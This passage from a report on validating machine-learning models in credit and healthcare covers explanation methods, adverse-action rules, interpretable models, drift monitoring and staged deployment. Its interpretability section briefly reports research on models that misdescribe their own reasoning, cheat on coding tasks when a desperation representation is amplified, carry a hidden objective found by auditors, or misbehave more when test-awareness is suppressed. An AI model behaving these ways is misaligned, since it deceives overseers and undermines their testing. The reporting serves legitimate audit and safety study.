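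Explanation methods are also weakest where validators most need help, in detecting a shortcut that they don't already suspect. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues tested the methods on this task and found them ineffective, especially for shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some explanations also pointed to a shortcut that the network didn't use.

The evidence from lending is better. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026) cites its earlier research with Stanford economists, in which many SHAP-based tools reliably identified inputs that mattered to a credit model's predictions, while some other tools did not. The researchers tested the tools by changing the inputs they identified and measuring the effect on the score. A validator can therefore use an explanation to choose which input to test next, and treat the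 result of that test as the evidence.

### The reasons owed to declined applicants

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires a lender to give specific reasons when it refuses credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the principal reasons, and telling applicants that their score was too low is not enough. The regulation's official commentary adds that the reasons must describe the factors "actually considered or scored".

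This duty doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the lender needs a correct list of inputs but no theory of the network. But it must name a factor even when the connection with repayment is obscure. The commentary gives the example of the age of the applicant's car. If the lender refused a business mainly because its network gave a low score to a form from branch 12, the letter would have to mention the branch, and embarrassment about giving that reason could alert the lender to a problem with its model.

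The duty also covers business loans, though a business with revenue above $1 million generally has to request the reasons in writing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for Regulation B, says in its commentary that a lender may follow the consumer rules for every business, which would be the simplest course here.

The CFPB explicitly applied the duty to AI in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if they can't give specific and accurate reasons as a result, and that not understanding their own method is no defence. In a footnote, it noted that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

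The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, including a 2023 circular on the same subject (Morgan Lewis, *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*). It did not dispute the circular's reasoning in its withdrawal notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), and the Act, the regulation and the commentary still require specific reasons. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July, but the three changes described in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern other matters, chiefly the end of liability for policies that unintentionally disadvantage a protected group. Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, describes a new circular of May 2026 that restates the duty. The lender should confirm with the CFPB that this circular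 exists before citing it, but the lender's obligations are the same either way.

JD Supra's *CFS Bites of the Month* reports that CFPB examiners found car lenders using scoring models with more than a thousand inputs. Some of these lenders had never validated that their process for selecting the reasons they give for credit decisions produced accurate ones.

States are adding their own requirements. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data an AI system used to refuse them, and let them correct mistakes. A bank can meet the data requirement without understanding the network, because it knows what data it fed in. The advocacy group Better Markets complains that the OCC's November framework does not address the risk of AI refusing creditworthy applicants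 without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The group has also called for independent audits of lending models. These would help more than another explanation rule, because applicants cannot check whether the reasons in a refusal letter are the real ones.

### From Shapley values to a refusal letter

FinRegLab wrote its framework with large banks that were already building machine learning models for consumer credit. It rejects an early shortcut in which some companies fitted a simple regression to imitate the complex model and then explained the regression. Such a proxy can't accurately measure how much each input matters in the original model. LIME also fits a proxy, but only around one applicant at a time.

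Lenders tend to use Integrated Gradients for neural networks. It moves all the inputs together in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant's values and adds up each input's effect along the way. In the example f = x₁ × x₂, it gives the same answers as Shapley values.

The lender then has to choose the baseline. Regulatory guidance suggests comparing a declined applicant with people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average applicant, and it accepts similar methods. Many lenders compare with approved applicants, and some with the highest possible score. As with the three baselines for f, two lenders with identical networks could both follow the guidance and still give the same applicant different principal reasons. This is tolerable if each lender states its baseline and uses it for every applicant, because a lender that chose a new baseline for each applicant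 could usually avoid giving an awkward reason.

Grouping related inputs also matters because regulators discourage giving more than four or five reasons. In FinRegLab's worked example, the four largest Shapley values belong to measures of missed card payments (0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15). A letter with four reasons would repeat the same problem four times and leave out the rest. Adding their values makes missed card payments one reason with a value of 0.7, followed by high credit use (0.2), large unsecured balances (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy (0.1). This addition is valid for Shapley values but not necessarily for other methods. Careless grouping can also hide what the model is doing, so correlation between two inputs isn't enough reason to combine them.

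A lender's stated reason can name the right input but give the wrong direction. Models often learn that people who use very little of their available credit are riskier than those who use a moderate amount. "Credit use too high" would then be wrong for an applicant whose use was too low. The lender can plot the model's output against the input to find where predicted risk falls as the input rises. It can then reword the reason or constrain the model so that predicted risk never falls as the input rises, but the constraint may make the model less accurate if the pattern is real.

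To check the finished process, FinRegLab suggests taking a declined applicant, replacing all the inputs behind one reason with those of a randomly chosen strong applicant, and scoring the applicant again. The score should improve, and the reason should rank lower on the list. In FinRegLab's example, the number of missed payments falls to zero, and so does its Shapley value.

The change in the list is weak evidence, because an input that matches the baseline gets a Shapley value of zero however the network works. The change in the score comes from the network itself and is informative, so the lender should run the test on the lower-ranked reasons too, as FinRegLab recommends. Suppose that for 500 declined businesses, replacing the inputs behind the first reason cuts the average predicted risk from 35% to 24%, and replacing those behind the sixth cuts it to 19%. The letters would then omit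 the factor that mattered most by this measure, and the validator should reject the process. FinRegLab concedes that the test is imperfect, since related inputs in different groups can share an effect.

### What researchers have found inside large networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how a network calculates its outputs. They understood the small network for modular addition almost completely, but a language model has billions of weights, and each internal number takes part in many unrelated calculations. A popular remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the numbers in one layer as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these entries features, although they have not agreed on a definition.

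Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic built such dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, the largest with 34 million entries. One entry was active for the Golden Gate Bridge, and others for errors in computer code or for flattery. When the researchers strengthened the bridge entry, the model produced text about the bridge in unrelated conversations, including statements that the model itself was the bridge.

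A year later, Lindsey and colleagues traced how features in Claude 3.5 Haiku affect each other. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas and then for Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento. They also found that the model adds two numbers along parallel paths, one estimating the size of the total and the other working out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. A bank that uses a language model to assess applicants should not treat the model's account of its reasons as evidence.

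In 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has internal representations of emotion concepts. Strengthening the representation of desperation made the model more likely to cheat on programming tasks, which links a representation inside the network to behaviour a safety team would want to prevent.

All three findings rest on intervention. Observing that a feature is active when Texas comes up shows only a correlation, and the network may not use the feature. If changing the feature changes the answer as predicted, that is much stronger evidence that the network uses it.

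A convincing label is weak evidence by comparison. In 2025, Heap and colleagues applied Adebayo's idea by training sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. On the standard automatic scores, the resulting features were about as interpretable as those from trained models. An autoencoder's features can therefore reflect structure in the text rather than anything the model learned.

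#### How much of the behaviour this covers

The dictionaries leave a lot out. Those for Claude 3 Sonnet missed up to 35% of the variation in the layer they described. When OpenAI replaced one layer's numbers in GPT-4 with a reconstruction from a 16-million-entry dictionary in 2024, the model performed like one trained with roughly a tenth of the computing power. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried with their method, and even short prompts could take hours of human work to analyze.

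These figures measure different things, and newer methods may do better, but the figures show why a validator can't use such an analysis to rule anything out. If the analysis misses a third of what a layer computes, that third could include a dangerous calculation.

#### Full explanation or targeted use

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for complete coverage. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful requests than a linear probe, a much simpler tool. A linear probe is a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers, fitted to labelled examples. The team moved resources away from sparse autoencoders and later argued for a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers start from a concrete safety problem and use the simplest method that helps.

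Leo Gao of OpenAI has defended the more ambitious goal of understanding networks fully. He and his colleagues trained language models with most of the weights fixed at zero, which made the parts responsible for simple tasks far smaller and easier to follow. Such models take a lot of compute to train and are much less capable than ordinary ones. The argument for continuing is that a full account of a network would reveal problems people don't look for, as well as those that targeted tools find.

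The targeted approach currently has better results for validators. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, without that access, failed. The successful teams also searched the training data and questioned the model, so the exercise doesn't show how much looking inside the network helped, but it suggests that an auditor with full access has an advantage.

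#### Whether regulators accept it

No bank, medical-device or aviation regulator is publicly known to have approved a model based on mechanistic interpretability. The OCC's November framework groups testing, documentation, vendor risk and internal audit under assurance, meaning the evidence that a bank's controls keep working. A bank could include an interpretability study among its tests, but an examiner would have no agreed standard for judging it.

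Developers have begun to look inside their models as part of their safety reviews. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed internal representations related to recognising a test, and some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. That result was useful because it cast doubt on ordinary test scores. But it came from the company that built and sold the model, and outsiders couldn't repeat the study without the weights.

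The lender's validator does have the weights. Suppose the developers have removed the branch code, and the validator wants to know whether the network still infers the branch from postcodes. The validator can fit a linear probe to a hidden layer and, if the probe identifies the branch, remove the direction the probe found and rescore 2,000 applications. If 6% of decisions change, compared with 0.5% after removing a random direction of the same size, the network probably relies on the branch or on something closely related to it. That finding can justify rejecting the network. If hardly any decisions change, the network may still represent the branch in a way that a linear probe can't read, so the lack of such a finding can't justify approval.

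### Rudin's case for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that trying to explain black-box models is misguided when the stakes are high. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argued that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model on every case would make the model unnecessary. A person who relies on the explanation then has to trust both the explanation and the model.

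Rudin also argued that when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table, readable models are not usually less accurate. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, which may draw on more than 130 factors. A three-rule model based on age, sex and the number of past offences predicted rearrest about as well. She argues more generally that when many different models fit the data equally well, at least one of them is likely to be simple. She therefore treats the abundance of equally good models, which D'Amour and colleagues considered a danger, as an opportunity to pick a readable one.

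A readable model can be much more flexible than the SBA loan regression. A generalised additive model replaces each coefficient with a curve:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

Each f is a curve learned from the data, and a validator can print it and look for bumps. The last term is a grid for a pair of inputs, such as real estate and recession, that affect the outcome jointly. A model with 30 inputs and ten such pairs fits on 40 charts.

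Those charts can expose a shortcut nobody suspected. Caruana and colleagues trained such a model in 2015 to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and its charts showed that asthma lowered the predicted risk. Patients with asthma had died less often because doctors had sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the pattern to send them home, some of them would have died. A neural network trained on the same records could learn the same pattern without anyone noticing. The readable model had an AUC of 0.86, slightly better than the 0.85 of a random forest, a black-box method that averages many decision trees.

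People can miss a model's mistakes even when they can read the model. In experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who saw a clear model with two inputs predicted its outputs better than people who saw a black box. But showing people the model's workings made them worse at noticing its large errors, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A trained validator with time to study a readable model can find its problems, but the lender shouldn't count on a busy loan officer to do the same.

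### Accuracy on tables

Most of the well-known comparisons on tabular data do not test Rudin's claim directly. In 2022, Grinsztajn and colleagues found that tree ensembles, which combine hundreds of decision trees, beat deep networks on 45 datasets of moderate size. That result counts against the lender's network, but a model made of hundreds of trees is also too large for a person to interpret.

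Networks have since improved. In 2025, TabPFN, a network pretrained on millions of artificial tables, beat carefully tuned tree ensembles on tables of up to 10,000 rows, and a later version handles 50,000. TabArena, a 2025 comparison on 51 datasets, found that tree ensembles were still strong, but that ordinary deep networks had caught up when given more computing time and averaged across several models. Pretrained models such as TabPFN did best on small tables. A bank can therefore no longer assume that trees will perform best. Pretrained models are harder to explain than the lender's network, because their behaviour also depends on artificial data that the bank has never seen.

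In 2025, Kruschel and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common black boxes on 20 tabular datasets, running nearly 70,000 models. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability, and the best additive models were competitive with the black boxes on many of the datasets.

The evidence for choosing a deep network is weaker than it looks. *Deep Learning for Mortgage Risk* reported a large advantage for a deep network over logistic regression, but logistic regression includes curves and interactions only if someone adds them. A network that beats it may only be finding a few curves and pairwise interactions that an additive model would also find. However, the mortgage study used records on more than 120 million loans, and a network may well find real patterns in that much data that are too complex to show in any set of charts. The lender can't determine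 which is true in its own case from average results on public datasets.

### Images and language

Rudin's claim is much harder to defend for images, sound and text. A useful rule about a tumour has to combine thousands of pixels, none of which has meaning on its own. No model that a person can read in full comes close to a deep network at recognising objects or summarising accounts.

Rudin's own group has built partly readable networks. Its 2019 design for identifying birds compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities, so a user can see which wings it matched. It was about as accurate as comparable black boxes. A user can follow the final sum, but not how the deep network calculates each similarity, which is most of the computation. Two wings that look alike to a person may get a low similarity score, or the reverse.

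A hospital that insisted on a readable model for retinal photographs would therefore have to accept a much less accurate one or go without. Validators would do better to run trials like the one behind IDx-DR and stress-test the model with other cameras.

### When to try the simpler model first

When the inputs are named quantities in a table, a workable rule is to fit a readable model first and prefer it unless the network performs clearly better. The network's advantage should be larger than chance would explain, hold on recent cases and for the groups that matter, and be large enough to justify the loss of readability. For raw images, sound or text, the comparison can wait because the network almost always performs better.

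The lender's inputs are in a table. Its logistic regression got 3,000 of the 20,000 held-out loans wrong, and its network got 2,400 wrong. Suppose an additive model with ten pairs of inputs gets 2,480 wrong, so most of the network's advantage came from curves and pairs that people can read. The network alone is right on 540 loans and the additive model alone is right on 460, so the network makes 80 fewer errors. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √(540 + 460), or 62, which gives a range of 18 to 142 fewer errors. Because the loans aren't independent, the true range is wider and may include zero.

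The validator should choose the additive model here because it is certain to help in an examination, a refusal letter or a dispute over the branch code, while the network is better by at most a fraction of a percentage point. The network would be worth the trouble of explaining if it made 600 fewer errors than the additive model, or if the additive model's extra errors fell mainly on farms.

Sometimes the lender can divide the work between two models. If applicants submit their accounts as documents, a language model can extract sales, debts and overdue invoices, and the additive model can make the decision from those figures. The language model remains unexplained, but staff can find its mistakes by checking each figure against the document.

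## Setting limits on use and monitoring the model

Whichever model the lender chooses, it has tested that model only on certain borrowers in certain years. Because no accepted theory predicts where a network will fail, the validator should approve it only for conditions like those of the tests, and the lender has to keep checking that those conditions still hold. Suppose the lender uses its network and keeps the additive model in reserve.

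An untested group of applicants can matter a great deal. Say the lender signs up an online broker, which soon supplies 10% of applicants. The network's error rate on them, e, is unknown, and the rate for everyone else is still 12%:

overall error = 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × e

The broker's applicants introduce a distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was tested on and the cases it meets in use. The overall error could be anything from 10.8%, if the network is always right about these applicants, to 20.8%, if it is always wrong. A small test on the broker's applicants would narrow this range, but more tests on branch applicants wouldn't. If the network gets 30 of 200 broker loans wrong, Hoeffding's inequality puts its error rate on broker loans between about 5% and 25%, and the overall error between 11.3% and 13.3%. The lender should ask the broker for old loans with known outcomes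 before it accepts any new ones.

### Writing the operating domain

An operating domain is the stated range of inputs and conditions within which a model is approved for use. EASA requires one for aircraft but lets developers choose how to define it. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025) proposes a method borrowed largely from work on driverless cars. Developers list every attribute of the surroundings that could affect the system, then state which ranges are included or excluded. They also write a more detailed domain for the learned component, with the expected distribution of each input, and use it to check whether their data cover the conditions. Finally, they describe what the system does outside its domain.

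The lender's version could be short:

| Attribute | Inside the domain | What happens outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Loan size | $10,000 to $500,000 | A loan officer decides |
| Type of business | Any except farms, which had too few test loans | A loan officer decides |
| Source | The lender's own branches | The network scores the application but has no say |
| Missing information | At most two of the 30 inputs | Staff ask the applicant for the rest |
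| Economy | Unemployment within the range in the training records | The lender suspends automatic approvals |

The domain is complete only if it includes everything that affects safety, and nobody can prove that it does. At Mount Sinai, the make of the X-ray scanner mattered, but few people would have listed it. The OCC also begins its November framework with a system's documented purpose and permitted use.

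A person or an automated monitor must also detect when the system leaves its written domain. EASA (2026) released for comment a new issue of its concept paper that extends to operations with no human user present. There, the system itself would have to detect when it leaves the domain.

### Detecting unfamiliar applications

Software can easily enforce a limit on loan size, but unusual combinations of inputs are harder to catch. Splitting each of the 30 inputs into a low half and a high half gives more than a billion combinations, but the lender has only 220,000 records.

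Sudjianto and Zhang list several methods for finding unusual records. An isolation forest splits the data at random and flags records that a few splits are enough to separate from the rest. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a record is from the average, allowing for inputs that tend to move together. For two inputs x and y, each measured in standard deviations from its average, with a correlation of r, the squared distance is:

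D² = (x² − 2rxy + y²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose sales and staff numbers have a correlation of 0.9. A business 1.5 standard deviations above average on both has a D² of 2.4. A business 1.5 standard deviations above average on sales and 1.5 below on staff has a D² of 45, although neither figure is unusual on its own. If the inputs follow a bell curve, only 1% of ordinary businesses have a D² above 9.2, so the lender could send any application above that to a loan officer.

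These detectors measure whether an input is unusual, not whether the network is wrong about it. A detector would have passed the applications from the smaller lender that the company bought, because their branch codes were familiar numbers. Yet one version of the network got 23% of those applications wrong. Competent fraudsters also try to make their applications look ordinary.

The network's confidence is also a poor guide to whether an input resembles the training data. A ReLU network applies a linear formula in each region of its input space, and the outermost regions extend without limit, so its score can keep rising as an input moves away from the training data. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that such networks can give almost full confidence to inputs unlike anything in their training data.

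Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. In the 2023 edition of OpenOOD, a public benchmark, flagging inputs on which the model had low confidence gave an AUC of about 0.76 for pictures that resembled ImageNet's but showed other objects, and 0.85 for very different pictures. Better methods reached about 0.96 on the very different pictures but only around 0.8 on the similar ones. In 2025, Li and colleagues argued that the usual methods test for the wrong thing, because a network learns features that separate its training classes, and those features may not distinguish a new kind of object from a familiar one.

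Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 loan applications are outside the model's domain, and the detector catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. It flags 180 of the 200 unfamiliar applications and 490 ordinary ones. Loan officers would have to review 670 applications, and only about a quarter of those would be outside the domain.

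### Epic's sepsis model

Hospitals learned the risk of skipping local tests from a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies records software to many American hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. It was a logistic regression, but Epic kept the details private. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model's data came from three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

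In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. They measured an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they tested, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients.

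Part of the gap came from how sepsis cases were identified. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one of the researchers as saying that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it would reduce false alarms. Raising the threshold would address the complaint about too many alerts but not the low AUC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold.

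*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that tests of the Epic sepsis model elsewhere gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A later study, summarised in University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, cancer and patients with several conditions. A hospital could include those factors in the model's operating domain, but only after someone had measured their effect.

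In 2022 Epic released a second version, made of decision trees, which hospitals can adjust to their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits:

| Health system | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
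| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Epic's own figures were 0.83 to 0.86, this time close to or slightly below what hospitals found. The new version also beat the old one at every site. But if Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. The AUCs may also be a little high, because the alerts were already in use and could have prompted the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis.

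Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. This is a sensible limit on the operating domain, but at Michigan it excluded nearly a third of the patients the model was meant to find. A developer can improve almost any test result by narrowing the domain, so the validation file should give the share of important cases that fall outside it.

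In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Alarms that arrive a year late

The lender can monitor the network most directly by continuing to count its mistakes. Suppose loan officers still make the decisions while the network scores every application in the background, and 500 loans reach a known outcome each month. If the true error rate is 12%, the monthly rate varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.12 × 0.88 / 500), or 1.45 percentage points. The lender sets an alarm at 14.9%, two standard deviations above 12%.

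| True error rate | Chance of an alarm in a given month |
|---|---|
| 12% | 3% |
| 13% | 10% |
| 14% | 28% |
| 16% | 75% |

The alarm detects a rise to 16% in about three out of every four months, and goes off falsely about once every three years. False alarms would be more common in practice because the loans aren't independent.

A running total combines evidence from several months. Each month, the lender subtracts 13% from the error rate and adds the difference to the total, which it never lets fall below zero. An alarm set at four percentage points would take about five months on average to detect a rise to 14%, and would give a false alarm less than once a decade. Statisticians call this a CUSUM chart. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes several projects that use such charts to monitor medical AI.

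Neither alarm can go off until the loan outcomes are known. If a loan takes a year to count as repaid or defaulted, a problem that starts this January becomes visible next January. By then the lender has scored another 6,000 loans, and a rise in the error rate from 12% to 16% means about 240 extra mistakes.

The count also changes once the network makes the decisions, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. If 2,000 of the network's 2,400 errors in the held-out test were approvals of people who defaulted, then 11.4% of the 17,600 loans it would have approved ended in default. If only 400 of the errors were of that kind, the figure would be 2.8%. The lender therefore needs a new baseline for its alarm. To keep measuring wrongful refusals, it also has to give small loans to a few randomly chosen applicants whom the network would refuse.

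#### Signals that come sooner

Missed payments show up earlier than defaults. Suppose 11% of the loans the network approves end in default, and 35% of the borrowers who default miss a payment in the first six months, compared with 2% of those who repay. About 5.6% of all borrowers then miss a payment in that period. If the default rate rises to 15%, this share rises only to about 7%. With 500 new loans a month, an alarm set two standard deviations above the usual share would go off in about one month in four after the change.

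That is weak for any single month, but the lender gets six monthly readings before the first final outcomes arrive. The chance of at least one alarm across the six is about 80%, compared with about 15% if nothing has changed. The signal works only while early missed payments are linked to default. A six-month payment holiday would break that link, because even borrowers who will later default would have no early payments to miss.

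Changes in the applications are visible immediately. Banks often summarise them with the population stability index, which multiplies the change in each group's share by the logarithm of the ratio of its new share to its old one, and sums the results. By convention, anything below 0.1 counts as stable. If restaurants rise from 2% to 6% of applicants, the index for restaurants against everyone else is only 0.05, but the overall error would rise by about 3.6 percentage points if the network were wrong about every restaurant.

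Some failures cannot be detected from the inputs alone. *Continuous assurance for AI-driven clinical decision support systems* distinguishes dataset drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome. In a recession, for example, businesses with the same sales and debts as last year's applicants may default twice as often, and no analysis of their application forms would reveal it.

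#### Four hospital systems after approval

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four prediction systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. All had passed validation, and nobody changed the models or their thresholds. Kopanitsa measured AUC and the calibration slope, which shows whether predicted risks match real ones and is ideally 1. If predictions aren't also shifted up or down overall, a slope of 0.71 means that a predicted risk of 5% is really about 11%, and a predicted risk of 80% is about 73%.

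| System | AUC at validation | AUC after six months or more | Slope at validation | Slope after six months or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

In the first six months, the deterioration system's AUC fell by only 0.01, but its calibration slope fell to 0.88. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would have noticed the problem late, because a model can keep ranking patients correctly while misestimating their risks. The lender should monitor calibration for the same reason, since its approval cut-off is a predicted risk.

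Missing inputs and late data tracked the decline in calibration more closely than changes in the patients' demographics did. Kopanitsa found that these signals appeared before or alongside the decline, and a hospital can see them without waiting for outcomes. Four systems in one organisation are too few to show how common such declines are, and the associations don't prove that missing data caused them. The lender can still count blank fields every day with very little effort.

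*High Time for Pathology AI* cites a broader study in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 model-dataset combinations, but warns against treating this as the share of deployed tools that will get worse. It recommends separate thresholds for issuing a warning and for stopping use. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of reviews, suggests that many hospitals have neither. It cites a finding that 84% of frameworks for introducing medical AI covered planning, while only 24% covered improvement after deployment.

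### Limiting the damage

Some failures will trigger no alarm, so the lender also needs controls that limit the harm. A cap on exposure is the simplest because it works however wrong the network is. If the lender accepts at most 1% of its applicants from the broker, the overall error can't rise above 12.9%, even if the network gets all of them wrong. If it lends at most $2 million through the broker, it can't lose more than that amount plus the cost of lending it.

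Human review helps only if the reviewer contributes independent judgment. A loan officer who sees the network's score first may agree with it by default, so the officer should record a decision before seeing the score. Officers also need enough time for each file, which limits how many applications the detector can usefully flag.

A fallback model takes over when the lender switches off the network. The additive model is a good candidate because it was nearly as accurate. But it learned from the same records, so a recession could make both models unreliable at once. The lender would then have to rely on its loan officers or pause lending. Engineers working on ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, have a better option because they already have the right answers in a table of precalculated advice. The table is too large for certified aircraft computers. A network can compress it but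 introduces some errors, and a hybrid design called Safety Net keeps the advice correct. A lender can't do the same because it has no table of who will repay.

#### Utah's prescription pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a one-year trial in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. The trial limits the system to a narrow domain and releases it in stages. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the system treats only adults, can't prescribe oral drugs or treat severe acne, and must choose from preapproved treatments.

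A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before the patient receives it. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the system prescribes on its own and a physician reviews every case afterwards. After that, physicians check only a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that these checks will be weekly, whereas the company's description, quoted in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), gives a sample of 10% each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

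Passing these gates is weaker evidence than it may seem. A system with a true agreement rate of 93% would reach 95% on 100 patients about three times in ten. By the rule of three, no serious harm among 500 patients shows only that the rate of serious harm is probably below 0.6%. If the system later issued 1,000 prescriptions a month, ten of them wrong, a 10% sample would miss all ten about a third of the time. Much of the safety comes from the choice of acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, so the same stages would be inadequate for heart drugs.

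The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) usefully bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the system's outputs cause, and it requires all parties to sign any change to the approved plan.

Utah's earlier trial, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, has a slower schedule. Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians would review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, results from the first five months were encouraging, but they covered few cases and came from the company's own physicians. The state has started an independent review.

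The lender could use the same stages but would have to make each one longer. A physician can judge an acne prescription the same day, but a loan officer's agreement with the network shows only that both made the same guess. The lender should therefore wait for outcomes from one stage before starting the next, so each stage would take at least a year.

### Retraining and the FDA's change plans

When performance falls, the developers will want to retrain the network on recent loans. Retraining produces a different network, and most of the evidence about the old one doesn't apply to it. If the old and new versions each have an error rate of 12%, they could give different decisions to as many as 24% of applicants, because they might be wrong about entirely different people. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends finding the cause of a decline before deciding whether to retrain. If a broken data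 feed is leaving fields blank, for example, the lender should fix the feed.

A manufacturer normally needs to make a new submission to the FDA before significantly changing a medical device. Under a law passed in 2022, it can instead ask the agency to authorise changes in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. A plan describes the changes, sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each one, and assesses the risks. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, but only if the new version passes the tests in the plan. Changes outside the plan go through the ordinary process.

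The lender's validator could write a similar plan before the network's first release. The developers might retrain once a year with the same inputs and design, and test each new version on fresh loans. They would release it only if its error is at most one point higher than the old version's, its results for each important group worsen by no more than an agreed margin, and it still passes the shortcut tests. They would also count the applicants whose decisions change and send a sample of their files to loan officers. A new input or source of applicants would require full validation. The developers should keep the old version ready in case the new one fails.

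A monitoring plan can't fix the delays and gaps in the lender's data. The newest loans with known outcomes are a year old, and once the network makes the decisions, almost all of them will be loans to applicants it approved. If it wrongly refuses restaurants, the next training set will contain hardly any restaurants, and the next network will probably refuse them too. The lender's only new evidence about restaurants will then come from the small loans it makes at random to applicants the network would refuse.

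## Whether to adopt deep learning before a theory exists

A lender that has tested its network, restricted its use and set up alarms still can't explain why the network works. The lender can use it anyway or wait for a theory. Machine learning researchers argued publicly about much the same choice in December 2017.

### The alchemy dispute

Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht won a prize at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for an influential older paper. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists made useful discoveries in metallurgy, glass-making and medicine, but they also believed they could turn other metals into gold. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), Rahimi worried about systems that govern healthcare or could influence elections, and wanted society's systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge".

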